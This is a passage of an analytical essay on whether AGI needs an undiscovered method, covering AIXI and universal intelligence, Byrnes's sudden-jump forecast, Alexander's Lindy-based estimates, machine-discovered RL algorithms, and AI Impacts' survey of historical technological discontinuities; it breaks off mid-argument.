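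Suppose the agent faces two buttons and plans one press ahead. Only two programs still fit its experience. In the 3-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1, and in the 5-bit program, the right button does. The left button is therefore worth 1/8 and the right one 1/32, so the agent presses left. If that gives no reward, the 3-bit program no longer fits and is dropped from the sum, and the agent presses right. AIXI does this with every possible program, and for plans of any length up to the time limit.

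Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody had defined those problems precisely. The missing-equation argument relies on this same lack of a definition, and Hutter offered AIXI to supply one.

### Why nobody can run AIXI

To find K(μ), a computer would have to rule out every program shorter than the right one. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were known, calculating the expected rewards would be hopeless in practice.

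Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. Its computing time for each action grows as t · 2^l. A limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, gives roughly 10^30 candidates. Even if each candidate needed only one step, a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to choose one action. The system must also first search for proofs that its candidates don't overestimate their own rewards. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* puts the time for this setup on the order of L² · 2^L, where L is the length limit for proofs.

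*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describes the first practical agent built from the theory. The agent samples possible futures instead of examining all of them, and it replaces the set of all programs with a narrow family that predicts from the last D bits of experience. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the time needed to learn from each new experience then grows only in proportion to D. The agent needs far less computation as a result, but it can learn only patterns that show up in its recent history, so it lacks the generality that AIXI got from considering all programs.

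*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. It concedes that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. Legg and Hutter are among the co-authors, so the concession carries some weight.

### Is it a definition of intelligence?

Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, raised the most damaging objection. Program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) that the definition uses. Suppose a different machine describes the toy case's first environment in 5 bits and the second in 2. Agent A now scores about 0.053 and agent B about 0.241, so B is more intelligent by this definition, even though neither agent has changed.

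*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any policy a computer can run, including "do nothing", some universal machine puts that policy's score as close to the maximum as one chooses. The paper also constructs a machine that gives AIXI a strong initial belief in hell, an environment that gives no reward forever after one deviation from a prescribed policy. AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects more than a minimal reward from it, and so never tests the belief, because testing it would require deviating.

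One reply is that such machines are unnatural. Legg and Hutter argued that switching between reasonable machines changes complexity by only a small constant. But a constant of three bits changes the weights by a factor of eight, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a principled way to decide which machine is natural. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. The version Leike and Hutter discuss eventually approaches the best possible average performance whichever machine is used, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

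The same problem is mild for pure prediction, where a change of machine adds at most a constant number of errors. A predictor sees what happens next even when it guessed wrong, so it can correct itself, but an agent never sees the results of actions it avoids. Genewein and colleagues suggest training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources, so in practice their approach still needs the data set that the formula was meant to make unnecessary.

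Other critics reject different assumptions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, so it cannot represent the environment overwriting its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that can reason about themselves and others like them.

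Legg and Hutter say they don't know whether people would score well on Υ, because the human brain is specialised for human senses and Υ averages over every computable world. This is the most serious difficulty for AGI, since a system could do all the intellectual work that people do without a high score. Υ is an equation for general intelligence in a very broad sense, and it may not be the equation for AGI.

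### Does this rescue the missing-equation argument?

The objectives differ in where the target comes from and in what a computer can work out during training.

| Objective | What fixes the target | What training can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | A collection of examples | How probable the model makes each example, or an approximation, and which way to adjust the parameters |
| Denoising | A collection of examples and added noise | The error at every pixel, and which way to adjust the parameters |
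| Reward on chosen tasks | Whoever picks the tasks and the rewards | How well each attempt went, but not what the right action was |
| Universal intelligence | Every computable environment, weighted by simplicity | Rough approximations only |

So an equation for the goal does exist, and it is an RL equation because every V in it is an expected reward. Hutter calls AIXI an optimal reinforcement learning agent. This seems at first to strengthen the claim that RL is the general framework for pursuing goals.

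The support for RL is partly circular, though. Legg and Hutter put reward into the formula because an agent has to find out its goal, and they didn't want to assume that it understood language. Animal trainers use treats for the same reason. When some critics said the formula merely redescribed reinforcement learning, Legg and Hutter conceded that it follows fairly directly if you already accept that framework. Their reason for using reward is also weaker than it was in 2007, because a user can now give a language model its goal in a sentence. Somebody still has to decide what counts as success, and a number is a convenient way to record that decision, but this doesn't mean that a system must learn from reward.

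The formula also doesn't favour RL in the narrow sense of a learning rule. AIXI predicts what each plan would lead to and picks the best, whereas AlphaZero gradually adjusted its policy after good and bad results. This makes AIXI more like the robot that practised with cups and then planned inside its world model. Genewein and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that AIXI, though defined by an RL equation, could get most of its ability from its predictor. On their view, pretraining on internet text is a limited approximation of the ideal predictor, and the theory supports adding explicit planning. They call these arguments incomplete, and say it is an open question how far language models trained with RL learn to plan internally.

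Someone defending the missing-equation argument could still make the weaker claim that AGI lacks a usable equation, because nobody knows a tractable learning rule that comes close to maximizing Υ. It's hard to see how that supports the argument's conclusion. A missing learning rule is the sort of thing an obscure paper might contain, and diffusion was also a better method for a goal that researchers had already stated. The weaker claim fits the diffusion argument at least as well as it fits the missing-equation argument.

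The comparison with diffusion is still imperfect, because nobody can compute Υ to check whether an idea worked. Legg and Hutter proposed a practical test that would run an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts running time. Developers who train a model on many automatically checked tasks do something similar, except that they pick the tasks for usefulness. They have an equation they can use, but no assurance that a high score on their tasks means general ability, so a new method could score well without being a recipe for AGI.

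### Is the rest of the recipe known?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He published no recipe, so outsiders can't check the claim, and he had a commercial interest in making it. Whether the claim is true may also depend on how demanding the definition of AGI is.

A survey published two months later suggested the opposite. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked several hundred researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. This is better evidence of opinion than one executive's statement, but "current approaches" is vague. Someone could answer "unlikely" because they thought AGI required a revolution or because they thought it required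 a few ordinary improvements. Using RL to train language models to reason was also only just becoming widespread, so some respondents may have had an older recipe in mind.

The heads of AI companies disagree with each other. Demis Hassabis thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing, and that otherwise existing techniques might get there "with some innovation". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field is now back in an age of research, with much bigger computers. Transformer also reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. This suggests that the architecture isn't settled, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI thinks its recipe is inadequate, since a rich company would look for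 a better one anyway.

Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI lacks far more than an equation. He argues that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, that evolution found them through an enormous search with rich feedback, and that people have found few of them. Language models' impressive performance doesn't persuade him otherwise, because they need far more data than people and do much worse on new problems than a person with the same knowledge would. He contrasts them with children, who in his view mostly work out the concept of a chair for themselves and learn the word afterwards.

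Demski agrees about many of these weaknesses but doubts that they are fundamental. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers trained modified transformers on about as much language as a person learns from, and the models reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He also points out that developers have changed course when a method proved inadequate, adding training on human feedback in 2022 and on automatically checked reasoning in 2024. They don't need a complete theory of intelligence, because they can fail and try again. He puts the chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029 at around 50%.

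Some of the evidence has changed since that debate. Demski complained that language models asked for a new proof would typically produce one with a basic logical error buried in it. Genewein and colleagues now list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system generated in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. This counts against the idea that such systems can only repeat textbook material. It is weaker evidence about originality in general, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. Genewein and colleagues see no fundamental theoretical obstacle to taking the current approach beyond human level. They still name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses, and they don't rule out deeper flaws appearing soon.

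## Could one undiscovered method take AI from unimpressive to human level quickly?

Steven Byrnes thinks the missing part of the recipe is an entire learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that whoever finds it will go from a system almost nobody cares about to superintelligence within two years. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He acknowledges that most AI safety researchers think such a jump is extremely unlikely.

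### The brain as proof

The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards all of it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts from random settings, like an untrained neural network, and learns vision, language and everything else. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but these disagree and have produced only toy simulations. If one theory were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software with the abilities of the cortex. Nobody has done that, so the algorithm is still undiscovered.

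Byrnes's other argument works even if the cortex is less uniform than he thinks. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes for the whole body, at two bits per letter. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any further change in the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that language models lack it, so their developers compensate with vast amounts of computation and labour.

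The genome limits the length of the algorithm's description, but even a short algorithm can take a long time to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes, points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to develop one. The brain is good evidence that a better algorithm exists but weak evidence about how quickly anyone could develop it.

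### Why it might look useless until late

Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, but Byrnes thinks imitation also limits them to roughly what humans already know. He expects a brain-like system to learn without imitating human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on no language would never start producing any. A commenter objected that Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel had got groups of artificial agents to develop a simple shared language in 2017. Byrnes answered that those agents weren't language models and didn't imitate anyone, so they don't affect his point about imitation.

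Byrnes compares such a method to AlphaZero, which also started from scratch. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, and making it strongly superhuman then took very little more. He expects a new method for AGI to follow a similar path. It would get little attention or money until it could do things language models can't. Until then, he expects it to resemble probabilistic programming, a niche approach with a few good results and some enthusiasts, which most people ignore. To do what language models can't, the method would have to use language and do real intellectual work, and Byrnes can't think of an obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't already have stopped it from getting that far.

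Greenblatt looked at the records of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat better than the best. He thinks single runs exaggerate the speed, and estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers tune the system properly at each level. Someone who had reached skilled human level on ten chips could make that jump in the same time with 300 to 3,000 chips, which a large AI company could supply immediately. How much the need for extra computation would slow progress therefore depends on how much the method needs to reach skilled human level.

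### Byrnes's numbers

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware for training a human-level system | About one consumer gaming GPU (graphics processor) |
| Arrival of the new method | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |

In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years. The zeros in the table mean a single training run might pass both thresholds, perhaps within the same week.

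Byrnes expects training to need a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so his figure is about 2 × 10^22. He imagines researchers training the system in a couple of weeks on about ten H100s, a common data-centre chip. At a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second each, ten H100s would take 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days, so his two guesses are roughly consistent. Both depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in *Foom & Doom 1*.

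One commenter objected that a human-level system wouldn't fit on a gaming GPU. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes. This assumes that the algorithm needs a separate number for every connection, and nobody knows whether it does. Even if it does, about 3,000 cards could hold them, and many companies could buy that many. The objection makes it less likely that a lone inventor could build such a system, but it hardly affects a well-funded laboratory.

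### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known advocate of gradual change. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Byrnes associates him with the objection that somebody would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed. On this view, the more there is to gain, the harder people look and the sooner they exploit even a poor early version.

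Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated this in 2021. Yudkowsky, who has long predicted a sudden jump, argued that an early version can exist without being useful. The first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction came only an hour after one that almost could. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80% slower than their first successful plane.

Byrnes gives examples of ideas that people could have had many years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, but nobody was spending billions a year trying to improve suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, is a better comparison. It has a million-dollar prize, and excellent mathematicians have worked on it for generations, yet the proof may still turn out to be short. The comparison is also a reason not to expect success soon, since none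 of those mathematicians has found a proof. Another commenter made a similar point about neuroscience, an old field that has not found the brain's core algorithm and shows no particular sign of finding it in the next ten years.

Byrnes replies that five years can be a long time in AI. Large language models did not exist in early 2018 and had reached GPT-4 by 2023. Deep learning was still a marginal field in 2012. He doubts that anyone will find the new method in under five years, but doesn't rule it out.

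The heavy investment in AI today is some evidence for Christiano, because he expected it to come before AGI, while the sudden-jump view doesn't imply any particular level of investment. Greenblatt thinks this should shift the odds by only about a factor of two. Someone who started at even odds would still give the sudden jump about a one-in-three chance. The search for new methods has also been less thorough than the total investment suggests, since most of the money pays for bigger language models and very little goes to methods that might replace them.

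### Wouldn't progress be gradual anyway?

Software has advantages that brains lack. Developers can make a system larger, run it faster, copy it thousands of times and pool what the copies learn. Byrnes lists these advantages as reasons why AI wouldn't stop at human level. One could object, in Christiano's spirit, that developers would use them earlier, to compensate for a weak algorithm. If they had an inefficient version of the cortical algorithm that needed 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, they could run it in a giant data centre and get useful work from it for years before anyone found the efficient version.

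Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck kept a method that could already do impressive things well short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what that bottleneck would be. He adds that once researchers understand the brain in outline, they can look up the details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

One commenter suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works by small improvements, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and a system with eight of them should already be fairly clever. Another commenter replied that engineers developed the steam engine through cruder machines that worked, but if you copy a modern one piece by piece, it may do nothing until you add the last piece. Byrnes replied that partial versions could work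 and still impress nobody, because language models would do the same things better.

That reply protects his prediction but raises the starting point of the jump. If the new method attracts notice only after it passes language models, the best available AI jumps from their level rather than from zero. In the invented table from the first section, the new method's row could rise sharply while the bottom row rose much less. As language models improve, people will already find AI more impressive when the new method appears, and the jump will be smaller unless superintelligence is far above them.

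Greenblatt gives a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive to superintelligent AI in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI, though he calls this estimate unstable. He thinks a smaller surprise, worth at least two years of normal AI progress, is more likely, with about a 10% chance before AI can fully automate AI research and about a 20% chance at any time before extreme superintelligence.

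### Will language models get there first?

Byrnes's scenario also requires language models to stall. He believes they will, with or without RLVR, but doesn't argue for it in *Foom & Doom 1* and says everyone will find out quite soon. The batch of mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues list came more than a year after he wrote, and it counts against the idea that language models are limited to existing human knowledge. It is weaker evidence about whether a language model could build a billion-dollar company on its own, which is his test. In 2025 Greenblatt thought if AGI arrived before 2035, there was a 65% chance it would come mainly from scaled-up language models, including ones trained with RL.

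Byrnes also doubts that developers could smooth the transition by combining the new method with language models, as Greenblatt suggested. He gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand. If a device in her brain made her repeat his words whenever the same situation came up, she would probably learn less. Greenblatt replied that human learners do benefit from data about other people, whether you call this imitation or prediction, and that developers only need to find some way to use such data. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, started from human games and reached a very high level, so the combination isn't hopeless in principle.

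Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played reasonably well until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt accepts some of the analogy but notes that it implies language models would automate a substantial part of human work before the new method beat them. Byrnes expects the new method to arrive in an otherwise ordinary world, so his analogy supports Greenblatt's picture better than his own.

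### What experience costs

Even an excellent learning algorithm needs something to learn from. A Go program can get unlimited practice by playing itself, and the rules determine who won. Several commenters objected that most work isn't like this. A chemistry experiment can't finish before the reaction does, and testing ideas in the real world uses resources that would be hard to hide. Another commenter argued that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of careful training by adults before it can do anything interesting.

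Byrnes thinks a cheap training environment would be enough. He suggests existing simulations, where the system could do things like stack blocks, plus free two-way access to the internet, especially YouTube. He argues that bright, curious people teach themselves from libraries without anyone setting them homework. The commenter replied that these people still learned language and much else from adults, and that he knew of no brilliant people who had been feral children. This shows that a good algorithm isn't enough, but not that the environment would be expensive, since recordings of human life are plentiful.

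Byrnes accepts that a superintelligence wouldn't know things it had no way of finding out. He imagines one that has never heard of cryptocurrency. After a day of reading about it and experimenting with the code, it would be ahead of any human expert. Cryptocurrency is a convenient example because nearly everything about it is text or software, whereas learning biology would involve more waiting for experiments.

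The researchers developing the method also have to wait for training runs to finish. If a full run takes two weeks, they can do about 50 in a row in two years. Running several at once helps them compare variations, but if a problem appears only near the end of training, they still need one full run to find it and another to confirm that they fixed it. Fifty runs may be enough if only a few such problems remain, but if each run took six months, there would be time for only four. Byrnes's two-year limit therefore depends heavily on his guess about how little computation the method will need.

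### Alexander's three and five years

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI, and asks how long we would have to wait for something else that can. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things will probably last about as long again as they already have.

The rule follows from one assumption. Let t be the paradigm's present age and T its total life until a successor arrives. If we are looking at a random moment in that life, the share already past, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within the next x years if T is at most t + x, which means that the share already past is at least t/(t + x). So

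P(successor within x years) = 1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

Setting x/(t + x) to 1/4 gives x = t/3. Setting it to 1/2 gives x = t, which is the rule of thumb. Alexander dates transformers to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010.

| Paradigm | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

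Alexander rounds these to three and five years. He argues that even people who think AGI needs another revolution should give it a 25% chance of happening about as soon as language model enthusiasts expect AGI.

The formula isn't absurd when applied to the past. By Alexander's dates, the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, was nine years old in 1976. The formula would have given a 50% chance of a successor by 1985 and a 79% chance by 2010, when modern deep learning arrived. Deep learning therefore came later than the formula's even-odds date, but not surprisingly late, although one case is weak evidence about a probability.

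A bigger problem is that the estimate depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes training chatbots on human feedback, in 2022, and letting models reason at length before answering, in 2024. Counting from the 2024 landmark puts the 25% point only eight months away, while counting from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 puts it nearly 20 years away. The formula also gives even odds, one day after a new paradigm appears, that its successor will arrive within another day. This is because it assumes only that we don't know how much of a paradigm's life is left, and doesn't account for how research works. Alexander argues that later ideas may be harder to find, but that more researchers, and eventually AI, are looking for them. He expects this to make the wait shorter than the formula suggests.

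Alexander also treats the next paradigm as sufficient for AGI. He counts the transformer as a revolution, but it did not produce AGI. If only half of such revolutions would be enough, the chance that the right one arrives within three years falls to about 12.5%, plus a little in case two arrive in quick succession. Someone then has to develop it. ChatGPT, the first commercially successful product based on transformers, came five years after the transformer. He thinks most of that time went on building bigger systems, and since the big computers now exist, a company willing to bet on a new method could train it at full size quickly.

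This last point is in tension with his claim that a new paradigm would continue the old trend. He reasons that companies won't risk a new method while language models still improve with scale, and that if the improvement stops, they will need only a few confused months to try proposals they already have. The trend would plausibly continue if the new method were about as efficient as the old one. But if it needed only a thousandth of the computation for the same result, as Byrnes expects, companies could run it on the machines they already own and make a sudden gain. Greenblatt equates two years of AI progress with roughly 400 times as much effective computation, so a 1,000-fold saving would be worth about 2.3 years of progress at once. That would be a real frontier jump, though much smaller than the one Byrnes expects. Alexander's forecast remains a sensible default when nothing is known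 about the new method, but the large computers he relies on to shorten the delay also make a jump easier.

### Could AI find the method?

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes observes that human researchers developed every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the perceptron to the transformer, and that automatic search has at most set a few numbers in them. He expects language models to help with the next such algorithm as better programming tools always have.

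On a smaller scale, machines had already discovered learning rules when he wrote. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that worked out both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. It found its own alternative to the value function. The researchers trained the rule only on toy problems, yet agents that used it made real progress on Atari video games. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes a search for a learning rule within Mirror Learning, a human-made theory that supplies a template for sound algorithms. The researchers studied the rule they found and wrote a simpler formula based on it.

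*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) went much further. A population of agents plays many different games, and each agent updates its own network according to a shared rule. An outer process estimates how small changes to the rule would affect the agents' reward, and adjusts the rule to increase it. New agents replace old ones from time to time, so the rule also has to work early in training. According to the paper's abstract, the resulting rule beat every existing one on the standard Atari benchmark. Some of the predictions it taught agents to make had no counterpart in earlier methods, and they anticipated events such as large rewards some time before they happened. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary, the rule also worked on other sets of games, and a broader range of training environments produced a stronger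 rule.

This is a partial counterexample to Byrnes. Automatic search beat decades of human design at one part of the recipe, the learning rule, on an intensively studied benchmark. People still chose the objective, the architecture, the games and the form the rule could take. Nobody has shown that the discovered rule can train anything like a large language model, so Byrnes's remark about large-scale algorithms still holds.

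The search also took a lot of compute. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts it at about 600 million steps of play for each of 57 games, or 34.2 billion in total. Its own version used simpler agents, randomly generated games and about a 150th as many steps. Searches like these must train many agents to judge one rule, which is practical when the agents are small and the games provide a score. If judging each candidate for AGI took two weeks on ten chips, the same approach would be hopeless unless small tests predicted which candidates would work at full size.

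Language models can make the search less wasteful by proposing sensible changes instead of random ones. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model rewrites the code of three established RL algorithms, and the system uses most of its training budget on the versions that look promising. All three algorithms improved, and some of the new versions completed tasks that the original had failed. But every search started from an algorithm that people had invented, so the results are better evidence for steady improvement than for a new paradigm.

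AI companies now measure how much of their research AI does. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) reported that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security (2026) noted that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. These figures don't measure whether AI has ideas as original as the transformer.

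An outside test produced less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Such agents could still speed up the search for a new method well before they can direct it, because a large part of that search is the engineering needed to test ideas, most of which fail.

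One commenter told Byrnes that language models would presumably have to match good human researchers before they could find the new method by themselves. The discovery could still bring a very fast jump, but it would start from AI that was already transforming research, which few people would call unimpressive. Byrnes agrees that it could happen this way but isn't sure it matters, because he is worried about what the new method would do once it existed.

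## How often has technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

To learn what to expect from AI, the research project AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It published the results as *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020.

### Counting in years

Suppose a measure gains 2 points a year and then gains 30 at once. At the old pace, those 30 points would have taken 15 years, so the measure has jumped 15 years ahead. If some time has passed since the previous record, AI Impacts subtracts it:

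jump = (new value − old value) / yearly gain − years since the old value

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that usually gains 2 units a year but rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the usual rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. The same calculation works for a trend that grows by a percentage. At 5% a year, doubling takes about 14 years, so a measure that doubles within one year is about 13 years ahead of its trend.

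AI Impacts records jumps of at least ten years ahead of trend and calls those of at least 100 years large. Noisy or patchy data can produce apparent jumps by chance, so a researcher also judged whether each jump was a clear break from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the clear breaks robust.

The result depends on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a trend that assumes a straight line or steady percentage growth. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that acceleration shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years.

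Counting in years also makes jumps look larger in slow fields than in fast ones. The first section's hypothetical frontier jump, three and a half years of progress in one year, would count as only two and a half years. At Greenblatt's rate of about 400 times as much effective computation every two years, a ten-year jump in AI would multiply effective computation by 400⁵, or about ten trillion. A new method could therefore transform AI without reaching AI Impacts' lowest threshold.

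### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts studied 21 cases, from bridges to chess programs, and 38 trends within them.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column. One was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Until then, ships had been the fastest way across. Alcock and Brown's modified bomber averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

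Planes had become fast gradually, though. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean, so its speed didn't count as a crossing speed. Planes kept getting faster, and by the time they could fly the 1,600 miles or so that the crossing required, they were already much faster than ships.

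Nuclear weapons produced a much bigger jump. Chemical explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts equates to roughly 7,000 years of progress. They used a newly discovered source of energy, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A nuclear chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so designers couldn't start with tiny nuclear explosions and gradually make them larger.

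A third event involved superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and the next year a related one worked above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, so this jump was equal to 140 years of progress at that rate.

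In all three cases, a new kind of technology broke a record held by an old one, so each was a lineage change as well as a frontier jump. Flight and nuclear weapons also had to pass a threshold before they could compete, and Byrnes expects the same of a new method in AI.

After the 1987 jump, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, about 14 times the old rate. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and that faster progress could matter more than the jump.

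Some famous inventions, such as penicillin, produced no jump on the measures AI Impacts tried. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but the fastest fall began slightly before doctors could have used it widely. An earlier drug was already effective, though much more unpleasant to take.

AI Impacts also found large jumps more often in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Jumps of at least 100 years occurred in 11 of the 16 trends in product features and in none of the six trends closer to a product's purpose, although six is a small number. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because they were far more powerful per kilogram but not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect.

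One explanation is economic. If a faster bullet would make a gun a hundred times as useful, gunmakers will pay almost any price for it, and the cost offsets much of the gain. The ability to do intellectual work is closer to a main purpose than a side feature, so large jumps in it are probably less likely than the study's overall figures suggest.

### The trends were not a random sample

To find technologies that had jumped far ahead of their trends, AI Impacts researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora and searched for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong cases. They collected about 90 suggestions and studied those for which they could find data. Because they sought out jumps, their sample is a poor guide to how often jumps happen.

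AI Impacts found a large robust jump in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, but this doesn't mean that a third of all technologies have one. It calls its figures a loose upper bound. They are loose partly because some trends covered only short periods, so the researchers could have missed earlier or later jumps.

Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of a trend's total progress on average. A trend had an average chance of about 0.1% per year of such a jump, which would mean a 2% chance over 20 years. The yearly average includes long stretches of early history with few records, and most of the jumps came after 1800. Grace nevertheless concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

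Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had probably jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, including those in aviation, printing and aluminium, and guessed that about four of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump. That would be 8% of the 50 technologies, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

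The guess of one in three has some support. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on Sempere's list, almost all of which he considered big jumps, and had confirmed a large robust jump in three. But Sempere admits that his interest in jumps may have led him to see too many. A commenter disputed several cases, noting, for example, that a rapid rise in petroleum use shows people switching fuels, not necessarily a sudden improvement in what fuel could do. Sempere also thinks, however, that the robustness test excludes real jumps for lack of good data, including the fall in book prices after the printing press.

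He then raised his estimate for AI to about 30%, but said he hadn't done this in a principled way. The 8% is more informative, even though it comes from one person's quick reading, because nobody chose the cases for their relevance to AI or because they were known to contain jumps.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, without selecting them for suspected jumps. A model of flat periods and sudden steps predicted performance better than smooth curves did. However, the study counted any improvement as a step, however small, and recorded only products on sale, whose performance often stays the same between releases. The result shows that progress usually comes in steps, but not that those steps are as large as decades of progress at the earlier rate.

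### If intelligence is one simple algorithm

A general rate could mislead if AGI has some property that makes jumps likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines several such properties, including simplicity. The "one algorithm" argument runs as follows:

1. People tend to discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps in one.
2. If the technology is also very valuable, each step brings a great deal of progress.
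3. Intelligence is simple and very valuable.
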